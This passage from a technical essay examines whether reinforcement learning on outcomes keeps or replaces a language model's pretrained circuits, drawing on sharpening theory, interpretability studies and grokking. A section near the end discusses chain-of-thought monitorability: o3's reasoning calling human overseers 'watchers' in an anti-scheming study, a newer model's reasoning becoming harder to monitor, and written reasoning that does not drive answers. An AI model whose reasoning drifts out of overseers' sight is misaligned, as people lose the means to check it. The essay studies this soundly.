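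The comparison is weaker evidence about heavy RL. The GRPO models trained only on the MATH training problems, so the programming result compares power sampling with RL on a different subject. The largest advantage the paper reports, 59.8 points on HumanEval, is for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model isn't a base model, and GRPO had lowered its score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling to produce MATH500 responses that averaged about 680 tokens. That multiple grows with response length, and with the same settings it would be about 156 for the 12,000 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 used per AIME problem. Later work tries to make the method more practical. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

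There is also reason to doubt that longer RL runs simply move a model toward the base model's most likely text. Wu and colleagues measured entropy, or uncertainty, in ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that went through prolonged RL. The entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning they became more uniform, but the average entropy of its token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning its wording became less predictable. Reweighting by correctness could explain both changes, since many different texts lead to the same right answer. They are harder to explain if the model just follows its own highest-probability responses.

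### From probabilities to mechanisms

The theory covers only which responses become likely, not the computation that produces them. Huang and colleagues leave the representations that models learn under such training to future work, and Chen and colleagues note that their measure depends only on a model's predicted probabilities.

A model might get a certain kind of sum right 2% of the time because a tendency to guess usually overrides its addition circuit. RL could raise its accuracy to 99.8% by suppressing that tendency, in which case the old circuit survives and produces more of the answers. RL could also reach that accuracy by building a separate circuit that recognizes common sums and recalls their totals. Both networks could match the optimal distribution exactly on the training problems, but only the first fits the idea that mechanisms persist.

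Power sampling narrows this gap somewhat. It doesn't change the weights, so every correct answer it produces comes from the base model's own mechanisms. Those mechanisms must therefore be sufficient for most of what GRPO achieved in those experiments, though this doesn't show that the GRPO-trained model uses them.

The argument that sharpening preserves the base model's mechanisms also assumes that gradient descent strengthens an existing circuit more easily than it builds a new one. This seems plausible, at least for short runs, because training starts from the base weights and even large changes in behavior can require only small changes at each token. Moving a success rate from one in a billion to near certainty takes a KL divergence of 20.7 nats over the whole response, which averages about 0.002 per token for a response of 10,000 tokens. But the sharpening theorems don't prove this assumption,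 and a long run could make many small changes that together replace a circuit while its outputs stay much the same.

The derivation also treats every prompt separately, which a real network can't do because all its responses depend on the same weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, work out what follows. If training reinforces response $y$ to problem $x$ with advantage $A$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

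$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product measures how similarly reinforcing each of the two responses would change the weights. If it is positive, reinforcing one response also makes the other more likely, which is how practice on easy problems can help with hard ones. If it is negative, getting better at one problem makes the model worse at another.

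Nguyen and colleagues observed the harmful kind in their RLVR runs, where the models assigned less and less probability to the base model's correct solutions as training went on. Wu and colleagues found a related pattern in a later ProRL checkpoint. Compared with the distilled model it started from, the checkpoint gained verified successes on 48 questions and lost them on 175.

The exact theory doesn't predict these losses. At the optimum, no correct response is less likely than it was under the reference model, so apart from sampling luck, a model shouldn't lose the ability to solve any question. Shared weights may explain the losses, as may finite sampling, because correct responses that aren't sampled in a group get no credit and lose probability to those that are. In practice, RLVR is messier than reweighting, and the formula's elegance is no reason to think that the network itself has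 stayed the same.

### What the view predicts at parity

If RL only sharpens the base model, RL at the scale of pretraining should find rarer successes, because it uses more rollouts. Suppose a developer spreads its rollouts evenly over 100,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would come to 53 per problem, enough to expect one success where the base model succeeds about 2% of the time. Matching DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take 1.1 billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 11,000 per problem, enough to expect one success at a rate of about 0.01%. A solution that the base model produces once in a billion attempts would still be very unlikely to appear. Gains should therefore shrink as training uses up the problems that the base model could occasionally solve.

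This estimate assumes that the success rate on a problem stays fixed until training finds a success, but practice on easier problems may raise it first. Suppose a solution needs three steps, each of which the base model gets right once in a thousand tries. The whole solution then has a probability of one in a billion. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem about once in eight attempts, and RL can then reinforce the solution directly. Qu's failed runs show that this transfer isn't automatic, but where it works, a heavily trained model could solve problems that seemed out of reach for its base model without having learned any step from scratch. That would refute the crude version of the sharpening view, which concerns only complete responses, but it wouldn't show whether the mechanisms behind each step are old or new.

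The view's most useful prediction is about the base model's mechanisms, and it depends on the extra premise about gradient descent. If researchers identify a circuit in the base model, disabling it should still break the same behavior after RL that used as much compute as pretraining, even on problems the base model almost never solved.

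## Evidence from inside models that base models already reason

Nobody has yet run that ablation on a model for which a large share of training compute went to RL. But researchers have run related tests on models with little RL training, and mostly found that the mechanisms from pretraining still operate.

### An old circuit with new parts

Before reasoning models existed, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which thing goes with which, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts listed the contents of seven labeled boxes and then asked what one of the boxes contained. In LLaMA-7B, a base model, they traced the answer to a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group finds the box's position in the list, two more pass that position to the end of the prompt, and the last uses it to look up the object. When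 the researchers replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the 72 heads still matched the full model's 66% accuracy.

They then tested the same 72 heads in models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. In Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on user conversations, the heads scored 65% and the full model scored 67%. Goat-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic, had become much better at tracking boxes. Its full model scored 82%, and the same heads scored 73%.

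The researchers conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. The original heads still account for most of the performance, but for only 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in Goat-7B, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus another hundred. Monitoring only the heads in the base model's circuit would have missed more than half of the new one, even though the arithmetic training was supervised and involved no RL.

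Prakash and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters pretrained capabilities. That work relied on controlled experiments with models built using Tracr, a library that turns a known program into transformer weights.

### A base model steered by its successor

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether RL mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has. If it does, a base model should reason nearly as well as a reasoning model once something else tells it when to use them. They tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project that applies RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Another four are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT on reasoning demonstrations and then RL.

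The researchers first looked for the operations each reasoning model uses. They collected its responses to about 12,000 exam questions, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained an SAE on the averages. These SAEs had between 5 and 50 features, compared with thousands or more in ordinary SAEs, and at most three could be active at once. These limits force the SAE to sort sentences into a few broad types. Another language model then named the types, for example "Problem Decomposition." When the researchers retrained one of these SAEs from five different random starting points, 93% of the features matched on average, so the types aren't an accident of one training run.

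Next they trained steering vectors for the base model. They fed it text that the reasoning model had written and looked for positions where the base model's most likely next token differed from the actual one. They used the reasoning model's activations to label each of these positions with a sentence type. For each type, they trained a vector that made the reasoning model's token more likely when added to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through its layers. They also trained a small auxiliary network to set the vector's strength.

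The resulting hybrid generates a response one token at a time. Both models read the text so far, and if they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a sentence type, the hybrid adds that type's vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token. The researchers score the hybrid by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

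$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid accuracy}-\text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model accuracy}-\text{base accuracy}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its Open-Reasoner-Zero successor scored 97.2%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap between the other two. The other two benchmarks contain competition mathematics.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | 1,000 other MATH problems |
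|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Distilled models (average of four) | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Recovery for the RL-trained models averages 76%. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches its results only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones, because the student has to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the student can't.

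This is probably the best evidence for persistence in reasoning models, but the hybrid depends heavily on the reasoning model, which has to run alongside it on every token. The reasoning model determines when to intervene and with which type of operation, and both the vectors and the network that sets their strength were trained to reproduce its text. The decision to intervene may matter most. A disagreement shows that the reasoning model would have written something else at that point, which is a form of error detection. If RL had built a new circuit for noticing mistakes, the hybrid would benefit from it, and the result would still look as if RL had only improved the timing of old mechanisms.

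The researchers removed these ingredients one at a time in the 1.5B and 32B pairs, where the full hybrid recovered about 77% on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a random sentence type at each disagreement reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, while the larger one still recovered 28%. So the hybrid needs both the borrowed signals and the particular directions in the base model.

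They also argue that the hybrid can't be receiving answers from the reasoning model, since it steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens with a few vectors. This does not fully rule out the possibility, because fifty choices among ten types could in principle carry about 166 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. But nothing in the training encourages the model to encode answers in these choices, so this seems an unlikely explanation for most of the recovery.

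Some of the missing 24% could be mechanisms that RL created or rebuilt. Some could come from the crudeness of the method, which allows only one vector at a time from a list of 5 to 15 and can't represent an operation that develops over many tokens. The researchers say the low recovery for distilled models might reflect limits in how they trained the vectors, and the same limits could apply here.

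Part of the gap also comes from prompting. The base models and hybrids received a bare question, while the reasoning models received their usual templates and an instruction to reason step by step. With the bare prompt, Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B on all three benchmarks, so its scores probably don't reflect what it can do. Some of the 76% may therefore be ability that a better prompt would have brought out without steering.

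The pattern in the table matters more than the average for predicting the effects of RL at larger scale. On competition mathematics, recovery averages 93% for the two smaller RL-trained models and 52% for the two larger ones, where RL had also added more points in most cases. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern weakens the case for extrapolating to bigger models and harder problems. QwQ-32B, the one model here trained with both distillation and RL, behaves much more like a distilled model than like an RL-trained one. Developers now commonly combine the two methods, as DeepSeek-AI did for DeepSeek-V3.2, and base-model mechanisms may be a poor guide to such models even when the RL compute share is small.

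### How much of the gain is formatting

A model can score higher after RL just because it has learned to present its answers correctly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated this from better reasoning in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps, with a reward that required the right answer inside a specified wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. They saved 13 checkpoints and trained a single SAE on activations from all of them. Using one SAE for all the checkpoints lets it include features that RL added and keeps its features comparable across checkpoints.

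Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the delimiters around formulas and the start of new steps. Features for the things and units in a problem shrank. The largest changes were near the output, and about 86% of the total growth occurred in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features cause the improvement, the researchers added the directions of the amplified features to the starting model at layer 27 of 28. They graded the results both with format counted and with format ignored.

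| | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain. The paper doesn't derive this figure, and it doesn't follow from the table, where steering recovers 114% of the gain in strict accuracy. By either figure, the gain is mostly in formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly the product of the table's other two columns, wrapper use and format-blind accuracy. If RL had raised wrapper use to 53.3% without changing the model's answers, that product would still have risen by 87% of its actual increase. The 80% therefore describes how well steering reproduces a habit of wrapping answers. It isn't evidence that 80% of a reasoning ability was already there,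 because this short run added hardly any. RL's gain in format-blind accuracy comes to four more correct answers on a test of about 120 problems, a size implied by the confidence intervals.

Longer training gave a different result. Du and colleagues found that a shrinking learning rate had caused the early plateau, so they restarted from it and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Format-blind accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the model now used the wrapper 98.3% of the time. If the test again had 120 problems, that is 13 more correct answers, which is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gain fits the researchers' account, in which the model learns formatting first and its reasoning improves slowly. If they're right, studies of short runs mostly cover the phase in which RL elicits abilities the model already had, so they're a biased sample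 of what a long run does.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that do the reasoning, and identified a small set that is active late in solutions and on hard problems. Removing these features from the RL-trained model lowered its format-blind accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Forcing the same reasoning features on in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had gained in that comparison. The features exist before RL, but their activity fades as the starting model writes, while the RL-trained model sustains it. The researchers describe this as a computation that a model has to keep going, which a fixed vector can't supply. Their experiments don't show whether it is kept going by an old circuit that RL strengthened or by a new one, and their attempts at causal tests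 in 3B and 7B models were inconclusive.

The SAE analysis could also easily have missed a new mechanism. The SAE left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the mechanism could have been in that part. The researchers also measured the changes over training at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed a mechanism that operated only during the reasoning.

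Two simpler comparisons support the idea that much of the ability was latent. In one, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterward, and the original model solved each one within 64 attempts. In the other, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8% without any training, nearly the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore produced a gain 97% as large as RL's on GSM8K, but only 36% as large on MATH-500. As with the larger hybrids, the evidence for latent ability is weaker on harder problems.

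On its training problems, one heavily trained model's responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9, just an answer in tags, while the reward stayed high. On problems it hadn't trained on, it still wrote solutions of normal length and the reasoning features stayed active. Presumably it had memorized the training answers. If so, RL had added a second way to get the reward, which bypassed the old mechanism on the training problems and left it intact for the rest. Checking only whether the old mechanism still worked would have missed this change.

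Du and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, as finding that spurious rewards can improve accuracy by drawing on what a model learned in pretraining. If a reward carries no information about which answers are right, it can hardly teach the model new ways to solve the problems. But the improvement may not come from latent reasoning, because a model that saw the benchmark problems during pretraining could improve by recalling their answers more often. Such contamination would make base models look like better reasoners than they are, which is especially worrying because so much of the evidence comes from one family of models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, for example, point to earlier work in which Qwen2.5 base models reasoned well even without structured prompts.

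### Tasks with known solutions

Synthetic tasks reduce the contamination problem because researchers can control which strategies a model has seen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to match two known strategies to two kinds of disguised arithmetic puzzle, mostly within about 40 RL steps. Their control experiments are more informative about whether RL can supply a missing strategy.

SFT trained some models only on forward solutions and others only on backward ones. RL then trained them on puzzles with six to nine operations. On puzzles whose answer is the starting number, where working backward is natural, the backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0%, while the forward-only model stayed at about 11%. As the sampling argument predicts, RL could greatly improve a strategy that the model had and that suited the problem, but it didn't produce the other one.

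The improvement also depended on the difficulty of the puzzles used in RL. RL on puzzles as short as those in the SFT data made the single-strategy models slightly worse on longer ones. A further experiment chained puzzles together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Models that had seen two-part chains during SFT learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that had practiced only the separate parts didn't improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL can teach a model to compose skills it has learned separately.

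These runs were short and trained only small added matrices. They also used a KL penalty of 0.05, 50 times the coefficient for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which further discouraged drift from the starting model. The researchers say that new capabilities seem to emerge from continued RL on hard problems, and they call the mechanism behind this perhaps the most important open question their work raises.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of models trained on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to list every position and its best moves. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trained models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time. The original models did so 0.4% to 8% of the time, even when forced to use the required answer format, so formatting can't explain the improvement.

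Yet probes found no new information in the networks. In the largest Qwen model, probes already detected perfectly before RL whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a position was legal. They were less accurate at identifying the strategic situation, such as a threat the player must block, and at recognizing boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. Their scores on those two properties changed by no more than 0.005 during training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

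Something must have changed for accuracy to rise so much. Nagar and Tan argue that RL reorganized which features dominate the middle layers, making the stage of the game more prominent and the current player less so. Their measurement relies on t-SNE, which distorts distances when it draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, so it deserves less weight than the probes. Their claim also seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that changes in the same 1.5B model were largest near the output, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

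Activation patching gives a better idea of where the model decides. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and, while the model processed one board, inserted its hidden state for the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model then chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with a hidden state from an unrelated board. The same intervention at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So the reorganized middle layers don't seem to be where the model chooses its move, and the new skill probably lies in how it turns familiar information into a decision. This is evidence that representations persist, but patching only shows where the decision is available, so RL may still have built the circuit that reads them. Nagar and Tan also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, which they acknowledge would miss any circuit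 that operates only while the model writes out its reasoning.

### Distance from parity

All of these models are small or lightly trained compared with models whose RL is on the scale of pretraining. None of the studies reports an RL compute share, but we can estimate rough upper limits by assuming that each base model was pretrained on one trillion tokens. The newer models were probably pretrained on more, which would make their true shares even smaller.

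Krishnamurthy and colleagues' RL runs took two to three hours on at most four A100 chips. At the chips' peak speed of about $3.1\times10^{14}$ operations per second, that is at most $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations, or 0.15% of the assumed pretraining compute. Nagar and Tan made three passes over at most 5,478 positions, and trained some models on two tasks in turn. If we generously assume 100 rollouts of 1,000 tokens per position on every pass, their RL used about 0.4% of the assumed pretraining compute. Du and colleagues' longest run had roughly 2,600 steps, and each would have needed about 1,400 rollouts of 205 tokens for the run to reach 0.1%.

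| Study | Models | RL steps | Approximate RL compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and fine-tuned versions | none | 0% |
| Venhoff and colleagues, RL-trained pairs | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | not given | unknown, but far below parity |
| Du and colleagues, main model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 600, then 2,000 more | probably below 0.1% |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 500 to 1,000 | below 0.15% |
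| Nagar and Tan | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, 0.5B to 1.5B | 2,240 | below 0.5% |

The Open-Reasoner-Zero models are the ones whose reinforcement learning is hardest to compare in scale with pretraining. Under the same assumption, matching pretraining would take 750 billion rollout tokens. If the project had used as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each would have had to average more than 140,000 tokens to reach that total, but these models solve most of the test problems within 2,048 tokens.

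Another problem is that three of the four RL studies in the table started from instruction-tuned models. They compare one post-trained model with another, so their measurements exclude any changes the earlier post-training made to the base model's mechanisms.

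## The case that long training on outcomes reorganizes computation

A mechanism that survives a few thousand steps of RL could still disappear during a run hundreds of times as long. The reorganization view gives a reason to expect this, which rests on four premises:

1. An outcome reward depends on the answer and is indifferent to how the model reached it.
2. Each update changes the model that writes the next batch of training data, so small shifts can compound.
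3. A cheaper or more reliable computation gains reward once training can reach it.
4. Enough training brings more such computations within reach.

If all of this holds, a long enough run should replace many of the computations the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have observed that outcome rewards do not depend on the method the model uses and that the training data keep changing. It is mostly an assumption that better computations replace worse ones and that long training keeps making new ones reachable.

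### What supports each premise

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that pure outcome-based RL rewards correct outputs regardless of how the model arrives at them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured one consequence. They used RLVR to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 reasoning tasks and tested how much its answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. To do this, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer, $p_k$, with the probability after the full reasoning, $p_T$:

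$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart the answer's probabilities are with and without the written reasoning. A score of zero means that the model would have given the same answer without writing any reasoning. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Where the reasoning had little effect on the answer, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as training it to reason first. Adding a reward for a higher score raised the score and left accuracy about the same. Models could therefore be about equally accurate while relying on their reasoning to quite different degrees, and the outcome reward alone didn't favor more or less reliance.

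The training data change as the model does. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 responses at a time. DeepSeek-AI split them into 16 batches, trained on each batch once, and then had the updated model generate more. The 10,400 steps therefore used about 650 successive sets of data, each written by a slightly different model. The changes accumulated in at least one respect, since the model's responses grew steadily longer although length wasn't part of the reward. But this feedback between model and data can also fade, because a problem stops changing the model once every response to it succeeds.

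Rewarding correct answers regardless of method allows a new circuit to form but doesn't by itself favor one. A more reliable method still earns more reward, because it produces more correct answers. Suppose a model uses an old method in half of its responses and is right 90% of the time, and uses a new method in the other half and is right 99% of the time. In a large group, GRPO gives the new method an average advantage of about +0.20 and the old one about −0.20, so training shifts the model toward the new method. If both methods were always right, neither would have an advantage. The pressure to replace an old mechanism is therefore greatest where it often fails, and the reward creates no pressure to replace an addition circuit that always works.

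A reward based only on outcomes doesn't favor an efficient computation over a less efficient one that gets the same results. Something else has to favor efficiency, such as a limit on response length or an optimizer that penalizes large weights. A shortcut may also replace only part of what the old mechanism did, as when Du and colleagues' model stopped writing out solutions to its training problems but still wrote them out for other problems.

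The claim that long training keeps making better computations learnable has the least evidence. Game-playing systems trained from scratch show that RL can build circuits where none existed, and practice on easy problems can make harder ones solvable. But in Qu's experiments, models that had every necessary skill never found the right combination. New computations are also hard to recognize. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that it is usually unclear whether a new behavior was absent from the base model, merely improbable, or already in the pretraining data.

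### One circuit displaces another

The clearest case of continued training replacing a circuit is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers trained to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the entries in the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little in the first 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to do as well.

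Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. The training data were 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. By the end of training, the network represented each number as an angle at each of five frequencies, $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and combined the angles with trigonometric identities such as

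$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

The network then scored each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. The sum is largest when $c$ is correct. Removing these frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Because the researchers knew the finished circuit, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. Excluded loss is the network's error on its training sums after they remove the five frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the new circuit. Restricted loss is the error when they keep only those frequencies, and it falls as the new circuit becomes able to do the task alone. These measures divide training into phases. Each training step used all the training sums.

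| Steps | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training sums and doesn't use the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric circuit forms and gradually takes over the training sums | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Training removes what is left of the memorized solution | Rises sharply to nearly 100% |

For about 8,000 steps, the computation behind the network's correct answers changed while its error on both training and new sums stayed flat, so behavioral tests would not have detected the change.

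The network lost the memorized solution largely because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favors circuits that produce the same outputs with smaller weights, as the trigonometric circuit does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as a competition between circuits with different efficiencies. According to the survey, Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict and then confirm "ungrokking," in which a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorizing when training continues on a much smaller dataset.

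Replacement isn't inevitable even in these small networks. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on some operations, even with 95% of the table as training data. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) reports a later test of their 12 tasks, in which eight grokked reliably and four did not within 50,000 passes over the data. The timing also varies widely. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer learning addition modulo 113 memorized its training sums by about step 800 and reached 100% accuracy on new ones at step 1,939.

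### How language models differ

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on one task, starting from random weights. The solution that training later removed was only about 1,400 steps old and had no other use. A large language model learns its addition circuit over trillions of tokens and may use parts of it for many other tasks, so removing the circuit could lower reward on those tasks.

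Grokking also replaces a poor solution with a good one, since memorizing sums doesn't help with new ones. Pretraining has presumably already found fairly general circuits for common operations, so if the analogy holds, RL is more likely to remove a model's unreliable shortcuts than its addition circuit.

Weight decay was also far stronger in the grokking experiments. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, each step shrinks every weight by 0.1%. Over the 8,000 steps in which the new circuit formed, a weight subject only to decay would have shrunk to about 0.03% of its original size. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's learning rate was more than 300 times lower. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a common choice for language models, such a weight would have shrunk by only 0.3% over the entire run.

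Sources disagree about whether weight decay is necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without it or some other form of regularization, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. The random selection of examples at each step may have had a similar, weaker effect in that run. If so, weak regularization can be enough for grokking, but it may take far longer.

Repetition also matters for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network saw the same 3,830 or so sums at every step, and with enough data, the delay between learning the training sums and learning new ones disappeared. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) mentions an argument that grokking shouldn't occur with unlimited data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its problems only 1.6 times. This difference in repetition would shrink at parity unless developers kept adding problems. If a model with 100,000 problems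 generated 16 rollouts each time it saw one, the 1.1 billion rollouts needed to match DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take it through the whole set almost 700 times. The rollouts would still be new each time, which makes memorization harder than with a fixed table of sums.

### Drift in the reasoning text

No one has documented a comparable replacement in a large reasoning model, but people have observed that the text such models write before answering can become strange.

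DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and found that the reward slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages may have helped a little, or the added reward may have interfered with the main goal.

OpenAI's o3 used odd vocabulary, according to The Decoder's coverage of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "illusions" had no stable meaning and appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions." In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra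 model*. But Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also uses a different architecture, so more RL may not be the cause.

Korbak and colleagues had warned of such a trend. They argue that in earlier post-training, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged, which kept its text readable. Outcome-based RL lacks that pressure and might stop favoring readable text, especially if developers use far more compute for it. They compare the reasoning text to a network's activations because RL shapes both mainly through their effect on the final answer.

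This is some evidence that heavy outcome training moves models away from human text, but it is weak evidence that their circuits have changed. A base model trained on English and Chinese can already represent the same idea in both languages, so a small change near the output could determine which word it writes. The word "watchers" could likewise express a representation of human overseers that the model already had. Du and colleagues found that the change was concentrated near the output, with a maximum of 0.060 at layer 27 compared with 0.013 at layer 6, as one would expect if RL mostly changed how the model expresses itself.

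A transformer can complete a long series of dependent steps only by writing down intermediate results, so on hard problems the text is part of the computation. Even on these problems, the model could be using circuits from pretraining to read and write an unfamiliar shorthand.

Conversely, a model's computation may change while its text still looks normal. Yu and colleagues' models kept writing reasoning on tasks where it no longer affected the answer. Their scores don't show whether those answers came from a new circuit or from an old one that could produce them all along. Reading a model's reasoning therefore isn't enough to tell whether its computation has changed.

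### Why training might stay near its starting point

The best reply to the reorganization argument is that gradient descent that starts from a good solution tends to stay near it. RL begins from weights that already produce many correct responses. The gradient strengthens whatever produced them, and has less to correct as errors become rarer. Building a second circuit for the same job would take many coordinated changes that would not increase reward until the new circuit worked.

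Studies of RL-trained models mostly agree with this. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 component, the simplest possible change to a weight matrix, dominates RL updates and recovers the fully trained model's reasoning preferences. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied circuit activity after RL in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and suggests that RL makes their information flow more redundant. Redundant pathways could support a pretrained circuit, but they could also let the model do without it later.

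Grokking shows that a network can leave a solution that has almost no training error left to correct. The network had memorized its training data, but weight decay kept pushing it until it reached a different solution. Ungrokking is an even closer parallel to reinforcement learning after pretraining, because the network starts with the general solution and loses it. A pull toward the initial weights doesn't necessarily prevent a network from changing solutions. Power and colleagues found that weight decay toward those weights also improved generalization, though less than decay toward zero. But their initial weights were random, so there was no useful circuit to preserve.

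Whether training stays near its starting point therefore depends on how strongly it pushes the weights and for how long. If DeepSeek-AI had extended DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run to parity with the same batch size, it would have taken about 2 million steps. With the weight decay assumed above, a weight that nothing maintained would have shrunk by nearly half, compared with 0.3% in the actual run. With batches 16 times as large, the weight would have shrunk by only about 4%. So two runs with the same RL compute share could differ greatly in how much they erode unused circuits. The reply is convincing for short runs, and the answer to it shows only that replacement at parity is possible, not that it is likely.

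### What the view predicts for heavy RL

If RL at the scale of pretraining reorganizes computation, disabling one of the base model's circuits should have much less effect after that training than before. Replacement should be most common where the old mechanism often failed, and least common for simple operations that already worked.

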